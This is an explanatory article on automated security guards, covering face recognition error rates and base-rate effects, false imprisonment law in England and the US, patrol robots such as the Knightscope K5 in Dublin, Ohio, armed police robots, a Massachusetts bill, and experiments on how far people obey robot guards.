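# Automated security guards: authority, identity checks and wrongful detention by machines

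## What an automated guard does and when a stop becomes detention

An automated guard is a machine that checks people and stops them, or has someone else stop them. The best-known version in fiction is the "security droid". In the animated series *Star Wars Resistance*, such droids keep order aboard a refuelling station. Fandom, a host of fan encyclopedias, records an exchange in which a droid asks two citizens whether they are trying to incite panic. One of them, Kazuda Xiono, has an urgent warning to give and says that they are. The droid replies, "Confession received," and announces their arrest. It has applied its rule literally in an emergency, and the two have nobody to appeal to.

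Automated security guards are mostly gates, cameras and phone apps, along with a small number of patrol robots. They do parts of a human guard's job, which includes checking passes at a door, watching camera screens, walking a round and reporting what looks wrong. Many employers tell guards to observe and report, and to leave arrests to the police. Automating this work raises old questions about what gives guards the right to stop anyone and who is responsible for a mistake, and a newer one about how far to trust a computer to identify people.

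### The steps of a guard's work

At an office turnstile, a card reader or camera senses that someone has arrived. The system identifies the person from a card number or a face, then checks whether they are authorised to enter the building at that hour. It decides whether to open, refuse or call the front desk, and acts by releasing the barrier or holding it. Finally, if there is any review, a receptionist hears the complaint, looks at the record and perhaps lets the person through.

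Errors at these steps look the same to the person at the barrier. An employee refused by the turnstile cannot tell whether the camera failed to match her face or the personnel office typed the wrong end date for her contract. The two errors need different fixes, since better face recognition won't correct a wrong date. In the *Star Wars* scene, the droid picks up the words correctly, and it hardly matters who the two citizens are. The error is in the rule that treats an answer as a confession, and it goes uncorrected because there is no review.

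Most of the technical difficulty is in identification. A system needs a credential, which can be something a person has, such as a badge or phone, something they know, such as a PIN, or something they are, such as a face or fingerprint. A badge reader establishes only that the badge is present, so it will also admit someone who found a lost badge. Colleagues can easily share a PIN. A face is harder to share, but two photographs of the same face are never identical, so the system has to measure resemblance, and any cut-off will sometimes be wrong.

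### Verification, identification and the threshold

Face recognition can be used for verification or identification. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes verification as "one-to-one" matching, which confirms that a photo shows the same person as another photo, such as one in a passport. Identification is a "one-to-many" search, which looks for the person in a database. A gate that compares a worker's face with her badge photo performs verification, while a camera that compares every passer-by with a list of banned customers performs identification. The passers-by have made no claim about who they are and may not know the camera is there.

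For both jobs, the software reduces each photo to a template, a compact numerical description of the face, and compares two templates to produce a similarity score. The system reports a match when the score reaches a threshold the operator chooses. A false match occurs when photos of two different people reach the threshold, and a missed match occurs when two photos of the same person score below it. For a given algorithm and set of photos, raising the threshold gives fewer false matches but more missed ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

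NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) points out that the scores are not probabilities. A score of 97 does not mean a 97% chance that the match is right. One developer's scores run from 0 to 1, another's from 0 to 100 and a third's from 300 to 10,000, and the meaning of a given score can change with the next version of the software. Operators often use the supplier's recommended threshold, which the supplier may have worked out on a population unlike the one that will walk past the camera.

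Some systems use no threshold. In what NIST calls investigational use, a detective submits a photo from a crime scene and the software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. If the person in the photo is not in the database, every face on the list belongs to somebody else, so the false-positive rate for such searches is 100% by design. Avoiding a wrong identification then depends entirely on the person who reviews the list.

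### How accurate the software is

NIST has run independent tests of face recognition since 1999 and has evaluated more than 400 algorithms, according to the review *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025). The results on good photographs are very strong. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, the algorithm that ranked 112th of more than 350 on border-crossing photos in the March 2026 verification round missed 1.08% of pairs of photos of the same person, at a threshold that allows one false match per million comparisons. At a gate with that software, about one honest traveller in 93 would have to try again.

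Published figures for identification depend heavily on which mode NIST tested. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reported that in March 2025 the company Keyless came eleventh in a search of webcam images against 1.6 million mugshots, ranking the right person first 99.93% of the time. This investigational figure covers only searches for people who were in the database, so it does not measure how often the algorithm would wrongly match an innocent stranger. A miss rate quoted with a false-alarm rate is a fairer guide to an automated guard. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives both for the Japanese company NEC, whose algorithm missed 0.15% of the people it should have found while raising a false alarm in one search per thousand.

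Accuracy has improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, came first in most scenarios of NIST's August 2026 round, including a search of 12 million identities, and cut its errors on visa and border photos by more than 40% from its own 2025 entry. Its announcement gives rankings but no error rates. There may be little left to gain on the easiest images. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), a talk for the American supplier ROC, showed that one-to-one mugshot accuracy was almost flat over three years, while errors on heads turned more than 45 degrees fell by more than two-thirds.

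Guards mostly work with moving people and fixed cameras. NIST tests face recognition on video separately. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best algorithms of 2015 with the best of 2024 on the same footage. For each setting, it fixed the number of false positives and measured the share of people on the watchlist whom the software missed.

| Setting | Database size | False positives | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
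|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The improvement is large in every row. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the amount of footage and the permitted false positives differ, but their order makes sense because people at a boarding gate walk up to a camera one at a time, while the journalism footage shows celebrities, often in near-profile, and their reference photos are also uncontrolled. Distance also matters. In a separate long-range test with cooperative subjects, recognition was possible at 300 metres even through turbulent air, but fell off sharply from 650 metres.

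Poor images mainly cause facial recognition systems to miss genuine matches. Blur, low resolution, compression and a steep camera angle remove the detail that makes two pictures of the same face look alike, so genuine pairs score lower. Bhatta, Pangelinan and King (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, warned that accuracy can collapse when surveillance-quality images are compared with a database of ID-quality ones. The effect on false matches is less settled. According to NIST, a bad photo may raise or lower their number, depending on the algorithm, and they also occur with excellent photos. An operator who is losing too many genuine matches may lower the threshold, which will increase false matches.

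Large databases create a different problem, because each entry is another chance for a false match. Suppose the software falsely matches two strangers with probability *f*, and the database holds *N* people. If the comparisons are independent, a stranger's chance of matching at least one entry is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is close to *N* × *f* when that product is small. NIST gives a simplified example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in the database, in which *f* is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. A woman who is not in the database then has roughly a 20% chance of a false match (18% by the exact formula), 25 times a man's 0.8%, even though women make up only a fifth of the database.

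The gap in that example is invented, but real algorithms do differ between groups. In one NIST comparison, an algorithm produced false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. The test database held more than three times as many East Asian women, but that explains only a little of the difference. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. A buyer has to look up the exact product and version, because the best score of 2026 is weak evidence about software that a shop installed in 2019, and NIST also lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

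The simple formula has exceptions. Some developers adjust scores to the database or search an index instead of comparing every pair, and a few of these systems keep false alarms roughly constant as the database grows. A larger database still tends to contain a closer lookalike. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that scores between strangers drift upward as a database grows, while scores between true pairs hardly move.

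### What an alert is worth

A very low error rate can still leave most alerts wrong. In an illustrative case, 100,000 people pass a camera in one day, and 10 of them are on a watchlist. The system catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 in 6,000 of the other 99,990 people, or about 17. Staff therefore receive about 26 alerts, of which 9, or roughly 35%, are right.

This system has a 1 in 6,000 chance of falsely flagging a passer-by who is not on the list, but a person it has flagged has a 65% chance of being the wrong person. A guard approaching someone who has been flagged needs the second figure, though a supplier will naturally quote the first.

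The share of alerts that are right depends strongly on how many listed people turn up. With the same software, about 5% of alerts are right if the crowd contains one listed person instead of ten, and about 84% are right if it contains a hundred. This is why the same algorithm can do well at a departure gate and badly in a street. NIST contrasts boarding an aircraft, where nearly everyone is in the airline's database, with entering a football stadium, where nearly everyone is absent from the watchlist and the false matches therefore fall on bystanders.

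The assumed false-alarm rate of 1 in 6,000 is also hard to meet. By the formula above, a system searching a list of 10,000 faces would need a false-match rate of about 1 in 60 million per comparison. At the NEC figure of one false alarm per thousand searches, the same crowd would produce 100 false alerts, and 8% of all alerts would be correct. An operator could reduce false alerts by raising the match threshold, but the system would then miss more of the people on the list.

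A human reviewer could check each alert before anyone acts. If the reviewer rejects 80% of the false alerts and passes 95% of the true ones, about 3 of the 17 false alerts and 8.6 of the 9 true ones remain. The share of correct alerts rises to about 72%, which is a great improvement, but more than a quarter of the people staff then approach are still the wrong people.

It is uncertain whether a real reviewer would reject 80% of false alerts. The calculation assumes that human errors are independent of machine errors, which is optimistic because the false alerts that reach a reviewer involve the strangers who look most like someone on the list. Argueta and colleagues tested a related effect with photo lineups. Participants studied a target face and later saw a lineup containing five other faces and the target's closest lookalike from a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The larger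 the database, the more often participants picked the lookalike and the more confident they were in their choice. They worked from memory, whereas a reviewer can compare two pictures side by side, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Where the law requires a human check, above all in Europe, the outcome depends on how good that check is.

### Detention in law

A wrong alert becomes a legal matter when someone cannot leave because of it. In *Fermino v. Fedco* (1994), a case about a shop assistant whom store security questioned in a windowless room over a missing $4.95, the Supreme Court of California defined false imprisonment as intentional confinement, without consent and without lawful privilege, for an appreciable time, however short. English law is much the same. The claimant does not have to prove malice. The person responsible for the confinement has to justify it, and an honest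 mistake about identity is not by itself a justification.

The usual justification for a private guard to detain someone is citizen's arrest. In England and Wales, section 24A of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allows anyone to arrest a person they reasonably suspect is committing an indictable offence, broadly one serious enough for a jury trial. If the offence is over, somebody must actually have committed it; reasonable suspicion that it happened is not enough. The arrest must also be necessary for one of a few listed reasons, such as to stop the person injuring someone or making off, and it must appear impracticable for a police officer to make the arrest instead. Guards have no extra powers under this section. Get Licensed's *Can A Security Guard Detain You*, a short guide from the British security trade, says the same and adds that guards must explain why they are holding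 someone and may do so only for a reasonable time while the police are on their way.

California's rule on arrest, in section 837 of its Penal Code, is similarly narrow. A private person may arrest for an offence committed or attempted in their presence, or for a felony that someone has in fact committed. Section 490.5 gives merchants an additional power. A merchant with probable cause to believe that a person is stealing or has stolen goods from the premises may hold that person for a reasonable time to investigate in a reasonable manner. Most American states have some form of this power, known as the shopkeeper's privilege. It protects a merchant who is mistaken, provided that the grounds were good and the stop was brief. England has no separate power of this kind, so a store detective there relies on section 24A.

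These rules fit face recognition alerts badly. A guard who sees a customer slip a bottle into a coat has evidence of an offence, but a watchlist alert is evidence only that a face resembles one that this shop or another put on a list. Even a correct match does not show that the person has taken anything today. The shop may generally ask them to leave, which is not detention, but it needs more than a match to hold them.

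None of these powers belongs to a machine. The statutes give them to a person or a merchant who suspects or believes something on reasonable grounds, and neither legal system treats a robot or a gate as a person. A machine has no grounds of its own, and nobody can sue it. When a gate holds someone, a court would ask whether whoever installed or ran it had a right to hold that individual. The operator can't defend the detention by saying that the software made the match, because the operator meant the gate to close on anyone the software matched. If a lock simply jams, the more natural claim would be for negligence.

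A machine can detain people in three ways, and the law reaches each by a slightly different route.

An automated guard can block a person's way without detaining them. The old English authority is *Bird v Jones* (1845), in which organisers had fenced off part of Hammersmith Bridge for spectators at a regatta. A man climbed into the enclosure and the police would not let him go forward, though he was free to go back. The court found no imprisonment, because stopping a person in one direction does not confine them. A turnstile that refuses entry to an office therefore detains nobody, but one that refuses to let a person out may well do so if there is no other reasonable exit.

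An automated guard could also detain someone without walls, by giving an order that the person obeys. In *R (Jalloh) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2020), the Home Office had told a man to stay at home every night, with an electronic tag on his ankle and a warning of prosecution. It had no power to impose this curfew. Although nobody locked his door and he sometimes went out, the UK Supreme Court held that the curfew was imprisonment because he had stayed in under threat. By that reasoning, a recorded voice that tells someone to wait for the police could detain them if they reasonably believe that leaving will lead to force or arrest. Someone who stays only out of politeness is not detained. Whether a patrol robot with no means of holding anyone detains a person therefore depends largely on what it announces and whether the person believes it.

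Finally, a machine can alert a guard or police officer, who then makes the stop. Most of the serious cases are of this kind. The guard or officer uses their own legal power and needs their own grounds for it. Neither "reasonable grounds" in England nor "probable cause" in the United States corresponds to a fixed percentage, so a court could not decide from the number alone whether the 35% in the worked example is enough. That figure also concerns only who the person is. The officer must still have a reason to think that this person has done something for which the law allows an arrest. Without that reason, the person can claim for false imprisonment against the officer or guard who made the stop and, as a rule, against their employer.

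## A patrol robot in a car park: the Knightscope K5 and the powers of robot guards

In July 2025 the police in Dublin, Ohio, a suburb of Columbus, put a robot on patrol in the Rock Cress Parking Garage, a public car park by the town library. The robot, called DubBot, was a K5 made by the California company Knightscope. Vugrincic (2026), in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*, reported that in nearly ten months it identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests. The city ended the pilot on 12 May 2026 and sent the robot back.

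The deputy police chief, Greg Lattanzi, had said beforehand that two robots would help the department make the most of its resources, according to the Ohio broadcaster WHIO. The city intended the second for a park, Riverside Crossing, but never deployed it. Knutsson, a technology columnist for Fox News, attributed this to development needs and infrastructure limits at the site. The city had originally planned to pay $238,440 for two robots over two years. It paid $128,080 for the first year and expected $60,532 back, which would leave a net cost of $67,548 for the robot it deployed in a garage.

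The spokeswoman said the pilot ended because the robot "did not fully meet our operational needs". She gave no more detail, and the city may have little more to give. According to Knutsson, it collected no performance figures beyond counts of incidents, tickets and arrests, because it saw the pilot as a test before any expansion. The City of Dublin's *Public Safety Technology* page adds only that gate arms and mirrors have been added to the garage since the pilot began.

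### What a K5 does on its round

A K5 stands a little over five feet tall, weighs some 400 pounds, rolls on two wheels and has no limbs, according to Landymore at the news site Futurism. The City of Dublin's *Meeting Minutes, Chief's Advisory Committee* (2025) record Lattanzi telling residents that the robots would repeat a set route at about three miles an hour. The police chief added that they could not go to other sites because each depended on its own docking station.

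The robot's cameras record in all directions as it moves, and staff can watch the video from elsewhere. *Regulating Police Robots*, a survey by the legal scholars Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, lists number plate recognition among the K5's features and describes patrol software that detects predefined events, such as an open window or a person in a restricted area. Plate recognition reads the characters on a passing car's plate and checks them against a list, perhaps of stolen vehicles or of drivers banned by the car park's owner. When it finds a match, the system alerts a person at a screen, who can ignore the alert, speak through the robot's loudspeaker, send a guard or call the police.

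Members of the public can also call for help by pressing a button on the robot, which in Dublin connected them to emergency dispatchers. NBC News reported in 2019 that when a woman ran to an earlier K5 during a fight in a park in Huntington Park, California, and pressed its button repeatedly, the robot told her to step out of the way and drove on. The button was not yet connected to the police, and calls went to Knightscope instead.

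A K5 cannot hold anyone, because it has nothing to grip with and a person can walk round it, but it could still injure someone. In 2016 a K5 at a Silicon Valley shopping centre rolled over the foot of a 16-month-old boy. Knightscope called it a freakish accident and said that the child had run backwards into the machine.

A robot like the K5 comes closest to detaining people when it talks to them. Robots made by a rival company, Daxbot, told a visitor to leave a commercial campus in Tempe, Arizona. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, produced with the non-profit outlet Proof News, reports that a video of the visitor outwitting one of them became popular online. Ordering him to leave did not detain him, though an order to stay could detain someone. Experiments can test how readily people obey a robot.

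### The New York trial

New York's police tested a K5 in the Times Square subway station from September 2023. The mayor, Eric Adams, announced that it would record video but no sound and would not use face recognition. The robot patrolled overnight, and the city kept it off the platforms. Knutsson notes that it could not use stairs and that officers had to accompany it. The city let the pilot expire in 2024, and by then the robot was reportedly sitting unused in an empty shop. Officials did not tell Proof News why they had not renewed the pilot.

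The ban on face recognition addressed a common objection to these machines, which concerns recording more than arrest. The American Civil Liberties Union of Ohio was already worried about the growth of police surveillance technology in the state when Dublin was acquiring its robots, the public radio station WYSO (2025) reported. A K5 without face recognition still records video of everyone it passes, and somebody could later run a face search on that video unless a rule prevents it.

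### Deterrence, cost and danger

Supporters argue that a visible robot deters crime, costs less than a guard and keeps people out of danger. Dublin's zero arrests prove very little about deterrence, because there would be no arrests whether the robot frightened off every thief or the garage had no crime to begin with. To measure deterrence, the city would have had to count thefts and complaints before and during the patrol and compare them with those at a similar garage. Even then, the new gate arms and mirrors would have made it hard to isolate the robot's effect.

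Salem, Oregon, had the same difficulty after running three Daxbots in a downtown garage for three months to discourage trespassing. A police sergeant told Proof News that complaints were "drastically down" since the pilot ended, but could not tell whether the cause was a lingering effect of the robots or new traffic-calming devices. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, calls security robots "security theater". He accepts that visible cameras deter crime in some cases, but thinks it is unclear that robots prevent or solve more crime than people do.

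The cost argument is better, but it depends on how many hours a day the robot works. Dublin's original price comes to about $59,600 per robot per year, or $6.80 an hour if the robot runs continuously. American guards earn about $40,000 a year on average, or roughly $19 an hour before the employer's other costs. Dublin's actual spending over the 291-day pilot works out to about $9.70 an hour for continuous service and twice that for a twelve-hour day. On its podcast, the City of Dublin promised patrols around the clock, but the police chief had told residents that the robots would dock at night and perhaps in bad weather. On a twelve-hour day, the robot cost about as much per hour as a guard's wages, and a guard can also help people in person, for example by walking a lost child to the front desk.

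Fixed cameras also compete with patrol robots. Dublin credits its number plate readers, mounted on poles at the city's entry and exit points, with more than 130 investigative successes since the summer of 2024. The city's own count does not show how many of those cases the police would have solved anyway. Still, a camera at a garage entrance can record every car that comes in, while a robot on the third floor records only what is near it.

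Robots have clearly kept officers out of danger in bomb disposal and armed sieges, where an officer drives the machine by remote control towards a known threat. A K5 on patrol mostly passes parked cars, and the Dublin record contains no incident in which it replaced a person in a dangerous situation.

Buyers have often been disappointed. Proof News found at least 21 security robot deployments since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended. It relied on news articles and enquiries to contract holders, so it may have missed successful contracts that drew little attention. San Antonio's airport turned down a $21,000 annual lease after testing a K5 for a month in 2024. It said the robot had trouble with basic guard duties, including scanning badges and finding its way around, and did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded.

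### Robots built to use force

Some police robots can use force on people as well as film them. In 2016 Chinese developers unveiled AnBot, a patrol robot with an electric shock device that a remote operator could trigger. In late 2024 videos showed a ball-shaped robot called the RT-G rolling alongside police officers in the Chinese city of Wenzhou. Its maker, Logon Technology, advertises a net launcher and tear gas for it. The videos strongly suggest that police took the robot on patrol, but they give much less reason to think police would let it fire a net at a suspect.

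Chinese authorities have begun to use humanoid robots in milder roles, at border crossings and a road junction, that don't require them to seize anyone. In November 2025 the manufacturer UBTech announced a contract worth 264 million yuan, about $37 million, to supply its Walker S2 humanoids to a centre in Fangchenggang, near the border with Vietnam. The announced work at border crossings included guiding travellers, carrying out inspections and moving goods. The following month, traffic police in Hangzhou stationed a humanoid robot at a junction to signal to drivers and give spoken warnings to people breaking the rules.

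A robot doesn't need a weapon to stop people in the street. Isaacs and colleagues mention that Tunisian police used robots to enforce a curfew during the pandemic. Officers questioned pedestrians through the robots and had them hold identity papers up to the camera. The officers checked the papers and gave the orders, so these were police stops carried out by remote control.

American police have only rarely used robots for force. In Dallas in 2016, after negotiations failed, officers chose to kill a gunman with explosives attached to a bomb disposal robot. In 2022, San Francisco approved a policy allowing police robots to use deadly force, then reversed it after a public outcry. Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a drone that would carry one, then paused the project. Ghost Robotics has demonstrated a robot with a firearm. Little of this hardware is in regular police service, and in the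 documented American cases a human operator controlled the force.

### Who answers for a robot's stop

Suppose a robot in a shopping centre mistakes a customer for someone on a banned list and tells her to wait for the police. She stays because she fears arrest. There is almost no case law on stops by robots, but under the ordinary rules she might be able to sue any of several parties.

As with a gate, the shopping centre would have to justify a message it had set the robot to play. If a guard spoke the words remotely, she could sue the guard and usually the guard's employer too. The contract between the centre and the guard company may decide which of them finally pays, but it can't take away her claim.

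Constitutional law applies when police use the robot. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable seizures, and a federal statute, section 1983, allows people to sue local officers who violate it. A city is harder to sue because, under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), its own policy or custom must have caused the violation; employing the officer is not enough. A robot may make that easier to prove, because if the police department has approved a rule that the machine should order certain people to stop, the rule looks very much like a policy.

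The maker is the party least likely to be liable for a wrongful stop if it only sold the machine. Product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage, so it fits a child's crushed foot better than a customer's twenty-minute delay. This changes if the maker's staff also monitor the video and give instructions. Knightscope bought Event Risk, a nationwide security guard company, in 2026 and now plans to sell robots and human guards together. If a customer buys the whole package, one company could be the manufacturer, the monitor and the guard's employer.

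Isaacs and colleagues call existing regulation of police robots "anemic" and consider whether the law on officers' conduct could extend to the robots. They would judge robots by function, since the same machine may find a missing child in the morning and look for shoplifters in the afternoon. They also distinguish degrees of autonomy, from a robot that an officer steers to one that receives a general goal and patrols unsupervised.

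The rules for police officers are hard to extend to robots. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer who briefly stops someone must be able to point to specific facts that made the person suspicious. A robot's log may record those facts more accurately than an officer remembers them, but an alert that gives only a score doesn't provide them. Police may often use force because a suspect threatens an officer, but that justification doesn't apply when only a machine is in danger. The suspect may still threaten bystanders, as the Dallas gunman did. The legal scholar Elizabeth Joh was calling for rules on police robots in 2016, before many departments had bought them.

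### The Massachusetts bill

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* would make it a crime to knowingly use a robotic device to physically restrain a person or attempt to, to criminally harass someone, or to threaten to commit a crime. A first offence would carry up to two and a half years' imprisonment, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The bill would also ban making, selling, possessing or operating an armed robot, with heavier penalties, and let individuals sue over violations.

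*House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026), from House Speaker Ron Mariano's office, mentions exemptions for law enforcement but does not describe them. Police may use armed robots only to dispose of explosives, to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and for related testing and training. The ban on restraint applies "whether or not acting under color of law", so it covers officials too, and the police exemption does not mention restraint. A Massachusetts officer who used a robot to net a fleeing suspect would therefore seem to commit an offence. The wider exemptions are for the US defence department, the National Guard, and defence contractors and others with a waiver from the attorney general.

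The bill would not have affected DubBot, which restrained nobody. It would probably not apply to the shopping centre robot either, because telling someone to wait for the police is neither physical restraint nor a threat to commit a crime. However, its definition of a robotic device is broad. It includes a device capable of "movement" that operates at a distance from its supervisor in response to sensor data, and a lawyer could argue that this describes an automatic gate.

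Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs, testified for the Senate version in 2025. The main objection to such a law is that it would deprive police of useful tools. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a comparable bill in 2024 on that ground, according to the law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). Using a robot to restrain an armed man while the officer keeps a distance might be safer for both of them, but the Massachusetts text makes no exception for this.

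The Massachusetts House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral the next day to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means, and the legislature's formal session ended on 31 July without a recorded Senate vote. On 30 November, Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, that no laws protected Americans from armed police drones and robots. That is an overstatement, because Oregon, Vermont and other states already restrict weapons on drones, but it fits with the Massachusetts bill not having passed. The Senate could still pass the bill in an informal session before the term ends in early January 2027, though a single member's objection can usually block a bill in such a session.

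## Experiments with robots that check badges and give orders

A robot that cannot grip anyone depends on people obeying it. Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019), in *Trusting Robocop*, ran the experiment closest to the work of a real checkpoint. They showed 200 online workers a two-minute video of an autonomous robot guarding the entrance to a secure area. Two men present their badges in turn. The robot verifies each man's identity, tells him he may enter and gestures towards the door. It refuses a third man and directs him to the main security facility. He looks confused and walks towards the robot, which gives him a final warning. When he comes closer, trying to scan his badge again, the robot signals that it may now use force and turns a high-intensity strobe light on him. He covers his eyes and moves away.

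The researchers had told viewers that the light was a variant of a laser dazzler, which soldiers use to turn people back from military gates. They deliberately left it unclear whether the robot or the man was at fault, and nobody in the video steps in to find out. The robot uses force on a man who may be honestly trying to show his badge, but it does not detain him.

Afterwards the viewers rated the robot on ten statements, including "I would rely on the robot without hesitation". These measured their willingness to depend on it, which the researchers treated as trust. Further questions covered its ability to do the job, its benevolence (roughly, concern for other people's welfare) and its integrity. Gallimore and colleagues mainly studied differences between men and women. Women trusted the robot more, scoring it 3.89 on average, against 3.39 for men, and thought it more able and more benevolent.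 The two groups did not differ reliably on integrity. Gender accounts for only about 2% of the variation in these ratings, so it poorly predicts how any one person will react.

On a seven-point scale, both men and women rated the robot's ability a little above the midpoint of 4 and its benevolence well below it (2.62 for men and 3.11 for women). On a separate five-point scale, viewers were fairly willing to see such a robot at a military installation (3.46) and neutral about a government building (3.06). They were against having one on a college campus (2.57), in a hospital (2.40) or at home (2.00).

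Lyons and other colleagues used a similar video, again with a strobe-like device and three visitors, in *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021). This time they varied the robot's reliability and what the 320 participants learned about its intentions. Reliability affected both trust and perceived trustworthiness, and stated intentions affected perceived trustworthiness. So people care whether the robot was right to use its weapon, but onlookers at a real incident may not find that out until long afterwards, if at all.

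Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024), in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, asked another 340 people about a security robot, varying how much freedom it had to make its own decisions. Participants trusted the robot more when it was described as intending to protect people than when it was described as protecting itself. The stated intention seemed to matter most when the robot had discretion over how to act on it.

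European respondents in *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU* were similarly wary of robots that bar people from a building for having a fever or refusing to wear a required mask. They rated the threat to autonomy, safety, fairness and accountability as medium, and no other function in the survey scored higher on any of the four.

### A robot at the exit

People who rate a video of a robot risk nothing by approving or disapproving of it. In *Robot authority and human obedience*, Agrawal and Williams (2017) instead tested people who had not signed up for an experiment and wanted to leave a building. They used a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms and a torso that can rise. On two Sunday afternoons it stood in front of one of the main exits of a public building, blocking the way to the door and the button that opened it. When its cameras detected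 a face, it turned towards the person and said in a low voice that the exit was closed and that they should use the other one, which was 30 metres away. The door actually worked, and there was room to walk round the robot and press the button.

In a preliminary version, the robot only spoke and held a sign. Of the 37 people who met it, 29 (78%) went to the other exit. In the main version, it had no sign. If someone kept coming, it opened its arms and raised its torso at a speed that depended on how quickly the person approached. Of 48 people, 29 (60%) obeyed.

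People rated the arm-waving robot more aggressive than the version that only talked (2.35 out of 5 against 1.73), and the share who obeyed it was 18 percentage points lower. This is only weak evidence that aggression makes people less likely to obey, perhaps by prompting those who feel pushed around to do the opposite of what they are told. The groups were so small that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 12. The arm-waving robot also no longer had its sign, which may have been what persuaded people.

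Within the main version, people who obeyed and people who disobeyed gave the robot almost the same ratings for aggression (2.28 and 2.44). Even this comparison is hard to interpret, because the robot raised its arms only at people who kept walking. Those who disobeyed therefore saw more of the threatening display, and would probably have rated the robot as more aggressive whatever their reason for disobeying. The same problem affects their reports of feeling less safe. The safety question was also confusing, since it asked how safe people felt on a scale where 5 meant extremely unsafe.

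The result on human likeness has also been overstated. The 2017 summary reported that people who disobeyed thought the robot less human-like, and McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, cites the experiment as showing that people comply more with a robot guard they see as human-like. In the fuller figures, people who obeyed rated the robot's human likeness at 2.74 out of 5 and those who did not rated it at 2.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

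The overall obedience rate is the most reliable finding. Most people did as the robot asked, although they had never met it and had no evidence that the building's managers had put it there. People seldom ask a robot for its own authorisation. Obeying also took very little effort. Agrawal and Williams proposed repeating the experiment with a longer detour to find the distance at which people stop cooperating.

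### Tedium, punishment and manners

People are harder to command when the order demands more than a short walk. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier and colleagues had a robot supervise people doing a tedious computer task. About half kept going at the robot's urging after saying they wanted to stop. Participants protested more to the robot than others did to a human experimenter, and more people obeyed the human.

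*What Happens When Robots Punish?* (2021), by Jois and Wagner, is one of very few experiments in which a robot physically restrained people. Participants sorted coloured chips against the clock, and those who were slow or made mistakes were punished. Some were ordered to stop sorting for a set time, while others wore a robotic exoskeleton that restricted their movement so that they could not sort. Either the robot or a human experimenter administered the punishment. People complied less with the robot's punishments than with the human's, and they made more mistakes under threat of punishment by the robot. Jois and Wagner concluded that people may not grant a robot the social authority to punish.

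People can take a guard robot's order to use another door as information, since the door might really be closed. An order to stand still because of something they have supposedly done is much closer to a punishment, and the experiment suggests that more people would refuse it. However, the stakes in the experiment were tiny, as participants lost only a few moments of a sorting game.

Politeness may help to some extent. Inbar and Meyer, in *Politeness Counts* (2019), studied how people judge robotic peacekeepers, which would keep order and control access in public places. Participants viewed a polite robot more favourably than a rude one. An operator can apply this finding cheaply by rewriting a recorded message. Politeness would make a justified stop less unpleasant, but it would not correct a mistaken one, and the person wrongly stopped may be slower to object.

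### Believing a robot's warning

Guards and police officers will often work with a robot as colleagues, receiving its alerts and deciding what to do about them. In *Trust in the Danger Zone* (Lin, Panganiban and colleagues, 2022), 118 psychology students at the University of Central Florida played a soldier checking a convoy route with a robot partner. They travelled through a simulated town and stopped at 24 scenes. At each one they looked around for about 20 seconds before the robot reported in text whether the place was safe or threatening, and why. The robot gave half of the students physical reasons, such as a heat reading that suggested a fire, and the rest psychological ones, such as a facial temperature that suggested stress.

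The scenes also varied in how dangerous they looked. The safest had new buildings and one suspicious object, and the worst had boarded windows, smoke and people who seemed ready to fight. Trust in the robot was about 4 on a five-point scale when its verdict matched how dangerous the scene looked and about 2.5 when it did not. Whether the robot gave physical or psychological reasons made little difference overall.

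This is partly sensible, because a warning about a quiet street is more likely to be false than the same warning about a riot, just as a face recognition alert is more likely to be false when few people in the crowd are on the list. But the students had no feedback on whether the robot was right, so they could not learn how reliable its warnings were. Also, only two scenes had the sharpest mismatches, one a calm-looking place that the robot called threatening and the other a dangerous-looking place that it called safe.

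The students used the condition of the buildings as evidence. If people believe a robot more readily when the surroundings look rough, they will be less likely to question a false alert about someone beside a boarded-up shop than one about someone outside a new office block. A police officer who judges alerts this way will give some innocent people less benefit of the doubt because of where they live.

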